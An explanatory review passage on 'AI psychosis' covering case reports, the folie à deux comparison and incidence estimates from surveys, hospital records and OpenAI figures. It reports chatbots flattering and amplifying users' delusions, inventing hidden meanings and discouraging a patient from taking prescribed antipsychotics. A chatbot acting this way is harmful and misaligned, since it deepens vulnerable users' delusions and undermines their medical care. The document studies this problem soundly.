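*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose chat transcript was available. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o. By the time his partner and a friend brought him to a London emergency department, he believed his brain had been rewired and perfected.

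The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also told him he might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it said that manic people usually lack insight and that he was showing strength by checking. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused to take it.

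The transcript shows a chatbot encouraging delusions and interfering with treatment, but it can't establish that the chatbot caused the delusions. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause. If they are right, he is one of the people whose existing illness a chatbot made worse, although his illness was only days old.

An earlier case involved fewer drugs but just as little sleep. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who took prescription stimulants and had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she started using GPT-4o and asked it to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but after another sleepless night it told her she was "at the edge of something", and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

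Sleeplessness and delusion went together in both patients, which fits Alexander's comparison with mania. But the woman was already short of sleep before she first talked to the chatbot, so the delusion can't have started the cycle. Perhaps the chatbot did most harm by being available at four in the morning, when her friends were asleep.

### Who is the primary?

The user usually has the odd idea first, which makes the user the primary and the chatbot the secondary. This reverses Alexander's comparison, in which the user was the secondary. In terms of authority, though, the chatbot is the primary. The London patient had come to trust AI after years of reliable use, and he ignored his doctors in its favor. Alexander concedes that the distinction between primary and secondary "breaks down" here.

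The symptoms are also inconclusive. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), people in the reported cases mostly have delusions, and rarely hallucinations or classic disorganized speech. Alexander predicted this pattern for secondaries, but many actual secondaries hallucinate, so it fits chatbot users better. However, many of the chatbot cases come from the press, and journalists may not have asked about other symptoms.

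Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, accept folie à deux only as a metaphor. They argue that no dominant partner passes on a finished delusion, and that a chatbot has no beliefs to share. They propose instead an "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot copies the user's words and sentence structure, generates new material tailored to the user's life and ideas, and validates those ideas instead of questioning them.

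The word "sycophancy" doesn't cover the new material a chatbot can add to a delusion. In a case from press reports, a man asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A flatterer would only have agreed that the receipt looked suspicious. Secondaries in folie à deux rarely add delusions of their own, so in this respect the chatbot was more like a second primary.

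The spiral describes what chatbots do better than folie à deux does, but it doesn't explain who falls ill. Everyone who uses a chatbot encounters all three parts to some extent, and very few become psychotic. Augustin and colleagues accept this, and add that no reported case has shown that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### Whether it matters that chatbots have no beliefs

Dohnány and colleagues describe a chatbot as having "beliefs" only in the sense that it can play the part of someone who has them. This may make little difference to the user, since a message can be persuasive even if nobody believes it. It matters more for how long the delusion lasts. A human secondary still has the delusion the next morning, whereas a chatbot starts a new conversation without it unless a memory feature or the user brings it back. One person in Moore and colleagues' study deliberately brought it back by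 pasting a description of the chatbot's personality into one conversation after another. The London patient gave the same prompt to a different model and got a suggestion to speak to a doctor.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to no one*, argue that talking to a chatbot has the structure of folie à deux, but that the two sides share the form of a relationship rather than a belief. A chatbot's language implies that someone is there, and its tone stays attentive even when it denies being conscious. An attached user may decide that the company is restricting what the chatbot can say. The chatbot's objections also count for less than a friend's because, unlike a friend, it doesn't risk losing a friendship by disagreeing.

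Brosnahan and Lipińska's argument is philosophical, and they wrote the dialogue that illustrates the attached user themselves. The argument fits the chat logs in one respect, as all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. But about half of them also developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. The argument explains why someone might feel close to a chatbot better than why they would believe its claims about physics.

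### Isolation and length of exposure

Most of the pairs in the folie à deux literature were socially isolated, and Alexander's explanation also depends on isolation. But the London patient had a partner, a friend and a family who all tried to help, and the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report had a demanding job. Still, no one else took part in their conversations with the chatbot. The London patient says he started ignoring his family and friends as he grew attached to the chatbot, so isolation may be a result of these spirals as well as a cause.

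The time scales also differ greatly. In the later case review, by Arnone and colleagues, secondaries had been exposed to the primary's psychosis for an average of 73 months. The two patients with transcripts became ill within days. A chatbot might work faster because it can keep talking for as long as the user wants, and Augustin and colleagues mention a man who spent over 300 hours talking to one. But for these two patients, a simpler explanation is that drugs or lack of sleep were already making them ill.

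### Whether stopping the chats works as separation does

The London hospital's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and the patient improved over two weeks. But he was also taking an antipsychotic, sleeping again and no longer using drugs. He later stopped the antipsychotic against medical advice and still recovered, with group therapy and little chatbot use. His recovery shows that he could get better without continued medication, but it doesn't show that giving up the chatbot was the reason.

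The woman's relapse is just as hard to interpret, because it had several possible causes. Her delusions had cleared up within a week in hospital on medication. They came back three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants, lost sleep while traveling and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT.

Separation is also harder to enforce than in folie à deux. Psychiatrists can put a mother and son in different wards, but a chatbot is available on any phone. But if Mehta and colleagues are right that a chatbot's own earlier messages do most to sustain a delusion, even starting a new conversation with the memory feature off might help a little.

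Alexander's four groups suggest that the effect of giving up chatbots should vary. People who were already psychotic should stay ill, and lifelong crackpots should keep their theories but write about them less. A full manic episode needs treatment whatever set it off. Only the third group, whose ideas would never have surfaced in ordinary company, should recover just by returning to that company. To test this, researchers would have to follow people who give up chatbots and change nothing else.

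## How common is AI psychosis?

When Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is, the only available data came from a survey of the blog's readers. Two studies of hospital records and a count by OpenAI have appeared since. Each covers a different group of people over a different period, so similar figures can mean different things.

### Alexander's survey

Alexander asked readers of Astral Codex Ten to take a survey without telling them the subject, so that people who knew of a case would be no more likely to answer than anyone else. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, reporting 77 cases in total.

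To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, or 150 people in total. For 4,156 respondents, that gives 623,400 people, and 77 cases among them is about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, Alexander treated the rate as a yearly incidence and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

People may be bad at going through 150 acquaintances in their heads, so Alexander also asked how many of those acquaintances had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% had an identical twin, compared with a known rate of 0.4%, and that 1.2% were named Michael, compared with 1.3% in the United States.

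Respondents also described the cases, and 66 descriptions were clear enough to classify. Six people did not really seem psychotic. Some of them, for example, treated an AI as a romantic partner. Alexander sorted the other 60 into four groups:

- 19 already had a diagnosis of a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.
- 19 had never been psychotic but had a major risk factor, such as drug use, an obsession with conspiracy theories, or post-traumatic stress disorder.
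- 16 had no known risk factor and had merely become odd. They had taken up crystals or amateur mathematics, for instance, or thought that the AI had "awoken", but otherwise lived normally.
- 6 had no known risk factor and had become fully psychotic.

The last group is a tenth of the 60, so Alexander estimated the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 people a year, a tenth of the loose rate.

### How reliable the estimate is

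Epidemiologists use a similar technique, the network scale-up method, to estimate the size of groups that are hard to survey directly, such as people who inject drugs. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) explains that it relies on what people know about their acquaintances. Researchers ask a sample of the public how many people they know who inject drugs, then divide the answers by the total number of people the respondents know. Few people could state that total, so researchers estimate it from questions about groups whose size is known.

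Alexander's questions about twins and Michaels can also provide an estimate of how many people respondents had in mind. If 1.2% of 150 contacts were Michaels, the average respondent reported 1.8 of them. Since 1.3% of Americans have that name, respondents must have had about 138 people in mind. The same calculation for twins gives about 113. With these numbers in place of 150, the loose rate becomes 1 in 7,500 or 1 in 6,100. The assumption of 150 contacts therefore makes little difference, though it looks like the weakest part of the calculation.

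A bigger problem is that a man who believes ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission may tell nobody, whereas his friends would all know if his name were Michael. People in stigmatized groups tend to hide their status, which leads to underestimates, according to *Fast approaches for Bayesian estimation of size of hard-to-reach populations* (2018). Lonely people also appear on few lists of closest friends. If Alexander is right that the typical victim talks to a chatbot more than to anyone else, the survey was bad at finding typical victims. Alexander accepts part of this, and says the estimate covers only psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

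Mistaken reports would raise the figure. If respondents wrongly suspected AI psychosis in one acquaintance in 20,000, that would produce 31 false cases among 623,400 people, or 40% of the total. The same error rate would go unnoticed in the count of about 7,500 Michaels, so the check on names can't show that the survey works for something about a hundred times rarer.

The one-year window is also a guess. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and if the 77 cases built up over two years, the yearly rate would be 1 in 16,000. Alexander thinks the unusual readership makes little difference, because readers use AI more than most people but also understand it better. That is another guess, though the readers' friends and relatives are probably less unusual than the readers themselves.

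Chance affects the strict rate much more than the loose one because the strict rate is based on six cases rather than 77. The 95% range is about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,500 for the loose rate and 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000 for the strict rate. The six are also people whose friends mentioned no risk factor, but a friend may not know about a drug habit or an uncle with schizophrenia.

The strict definition, however, leaves out people whom psychiatrists would normally include. For example, a student who becomes psychotic for the first time after months of heavy cannabis use still has first-episode psychosis. Adding the 19 people with risk factors to the six gives 25 cases, or 1 in 25,000. If the cases that Alexander couldn't classify had the same mix, the rate would be about 1 in 21,000. This is an upper limit on new psychosis among the reported cases, because Alexander doesn't say how many of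 the 19 became fully psychotic.

Alexander published most of the data and invited readers to check the results, but nobody seems to have published a replication or detailed critique. He offers the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The loose rate is reasonable for that purpose, but the strict rate is much less reliable.

### Danish hospital records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), they searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. Among more than ten million notes, they found 181 that mentioned chatbots, concerning 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, and in 11 of the 38 it seemed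 to have made delusions worse. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to learn about their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Eleven patients out of 54,000 is about 1 in 4,900. The service covers a region of about 1.4 million people, so those eleven patients are also about 1 in 127,000 residents over nearly three years. In a population that size, Alexander's loose rate would mean 140 cases a year and the strict rate 14.

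The Danish count is far lower, but it is bound to be an undercount. Doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, the search terms were skewed toward one brand, and people who become odd but not seriously ill seldom see a psychiatrist. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but the records can't show how many cases were missed or whether the recorded patients would have got worse anyway.

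### The Vanderbilt study

In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues describe a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. They searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept the 73 patients who had a psychotic illness. Three raters then read the notes and classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

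*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the center gave mental health care to 215,712 people between December 2022 and April 2026. The 28 cases amount to 1 in 7,700 patients, which is close to Alexander's 1 in 8,000 only by coincidence. Alexander's figure is a share of everyone the respondents know, most of whom are presumably not psychiatric patients, over about one year. The Vanderbilt figure covers only people already in mental health care, over more than three years, and comes to about 1 in 26,000 patients per year.

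Comparing the two requires knowing how many people live in the area the hospital serves. If two million people lived there, 28 cases over this period would mean about 1 case per 240,000 residents a year. The true rate would be higher, because other hospitals treat some of the same population and doctors don't record every patient's chatbot use.

The study is more useful as a description of the patients. Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 by whether the chatbot had been a catalyst, an amplifier, a co-author or an object, the four roles that Flathers and colleagues distinguish. The psychiatrist John Torous, who helped devise the typology, gives examples in the Harvard Gazette. A chatbot would be an amplifier if a patient who had been managing an illness well stayed up night after night in a fake romance with it. A chatbot was a co-author when it supported a British teenager's claim to be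 an assassin, before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. A chatbot would be only an object if someone developing schizophrenia decided that it had supernatural powers, because the illness would probably develop without it. Torous considers the truest form of AI psychosis to be the catalyst role, in which a chatbot sets off psychosis in someone who was well.

A Russian news report on the study, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), gives all four counts: 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and one co-author. Catalysts therefore made up 11% of the 28 cases, close to the 10% of Alexander's cases that met the strict definition. But the criteria differ, and with only three catalysts the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 28%.

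Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients with delusions about AI but no documented use of it. The low number of catalysts is compatible with this, because psychosis often develops for weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it, and a chatbot can make it worse during that time. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in this early stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, psychosis may lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them.

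The classification also depends on where raters set the boundary between amplifier and catalyst. Only 11 of the 28 patients had previously been psychotic, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which these seven may not have had. The rating system has not been clinically validated, so the number of catalysts could easily be higher or lower than three.

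The share of people with earlier psychosis also varies with where researchers look for cases. About a third of Alexander's 60 cases and 39% of the Vanderbilt patients had been psychotic before. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyzes 185 reports that people volunteered, puts the share at 5.9%. Even if all of those people were among the 102 who clearly had delusions, they would make up only 11% of that group. Perhaps people with a long history of psychosis are less likely to blame a chatbot, or less likely to answer a survey about it. These reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because there is no way to tell how many people could have sent one in.

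### OpenAI's count

In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this meant about 560,000 people.

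This is 1 in 1,400 users in a single week, almost six times Alexander's loose rate for a whole year. But OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. A man with long-standing schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and mentions the voices he hears could be in the 0.07%. Any service with 800 million users will have many with psychosis.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives, which can greatly inflate estimates of how common a rare condition is. Suppose 100 users in a million are having such an emergency, and the system flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,900. It would classify more than 99.9% of users correctly but report a rate of 0.07%, seven times the true rate. The system will also miss people who hide or don't mention their symptoms.

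*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures "reality distortion potential", the extent to which an AI limits a user's ability to perceive the world accurately. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* quotes its finding that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A conversation can qualify because the AI supported false claims, even if the user shows no sign of psychosis, and one heavy user can have hundreds of conversations. Neither this figure nor OpenAI's can be converted into an incidence of AI psychosis.

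| Source | People counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | 77 reported by people close to them | 623,400 assumed contacts | About a year (assumed) | 1 in 8,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | 6 newly and fully psychotic | 623,400 assumed contacts | About a year (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Danish records, from Petrova | 11 with worsened delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 34 months | 1 in 4,900 |
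| Vanderbilt records, from Psychiatric News | 28 with AI psychosis | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months | 1 in 7,700 |
| OpenAI | About 560,000 with possible signs | About 800 million users | One week | 1 in 1,400 |

### Comparison with ordinary psychosis

A large meta-analysis estimated the incidence of all psychotic disorders at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, and other estimates are closer to 50. Alexander's strict rate of 1 per 100,000 would be 2% to 4% of these totals. The broader rate of 4 to 5 per 100,000, which includes people with risk factors, would mean that chatbots were involved in 8% to 18% of first episodes.

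The upper end of this range is hard to believe. At 18%, a psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis would see a chatbot case in every five or six new patients. Torous, who has that specialty, expected to see many such patients after reading the news, but he didn't. At the usual incidence, about 1,000 people in the Danish region would have had a first episode of psychosis during the study, yet the researchers found only 11 patients, first-episode or not, whose delusions a chatbot seemed to have made worse. Doctors who don't ask about chatbots will miss cases, but they would have to miss nearly all of them for the 18% figure to be right.

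Even low rates mean many people when a billion use chatbots. The strict rate would give 10,000 new cases a year, with chance alone allowing a range of about 3,500 to 21,000. The broader rate would give 40,000 to 47,000. The loose rate would give 100,000 or more, but that includes people who were already ill and people who had only become odd. For comparison, at the incidence in the meta-analysis, about 266,000 people in a billion would have a first episode of psychosis each year.

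These totals come from applying Alexander's rates to chatbot users, but the survey's 623,400 contacts included people who never used a chatbot. If only half of the contacts used one, the rate among users would double, and so would the totals.

The strict rate would be hard to detect in public health statistics. A country of ten million would normally have about 2,660 first episodes of psychosis a year, and chance alone could move that number by 100 in either direction, which is as many as the strict rate would add. The broader rate would add 400 or more, an increase that good records should show if these people would otherwise have stayed well. Shah and Morrin call for studies that follow whole populations over time, and such studies could at least rule out the higher estimates.

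### Why folie à deux sets no upper limit

Folie à deux appears to be rare, though the often-cited share of hospital admissions doesn't measure its incidence. Even if AI psychosis works in a similar way, it may not be as rare, because the number of cases depends on how many people are exposed as well as on how dangerous the exposure is.

People who take on another person's delusion usually live closely with that person, often with little other company. If one person in 1,000 lives like this with someone who is psychotic, and one in 100 of them takes on the delusion each year, there will be 1 new case per 100,000 people each year. If a quarter of the population confides in chatbots and 1 in 25,000 of them becomes delusional as a result each year, there will be just as many new cases, even though each person's risk is 250 times lower. These risks are invented, but many people do use chatbots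 in this way. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship.

The comparison with folie à deux doesn't establish a minimum rate of AI psychosis either. Most people who live with a psychotic relative never share the delusions, and most chatbots are far less insistent than a frightened relative who believes the neighbors are poisoning the water.

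The number of cases could also change much faster than in folie à deux. A psychotic person can influence only the few people around them, but a company can make its chatbot more sycophantic for millions of users at once. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though only 57% of the study period did. More people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about the problem, so GPT-4o may not be the cause. But if it contributed at all, Alexander's 2025 estimate could be badly wrong for later chatbots.
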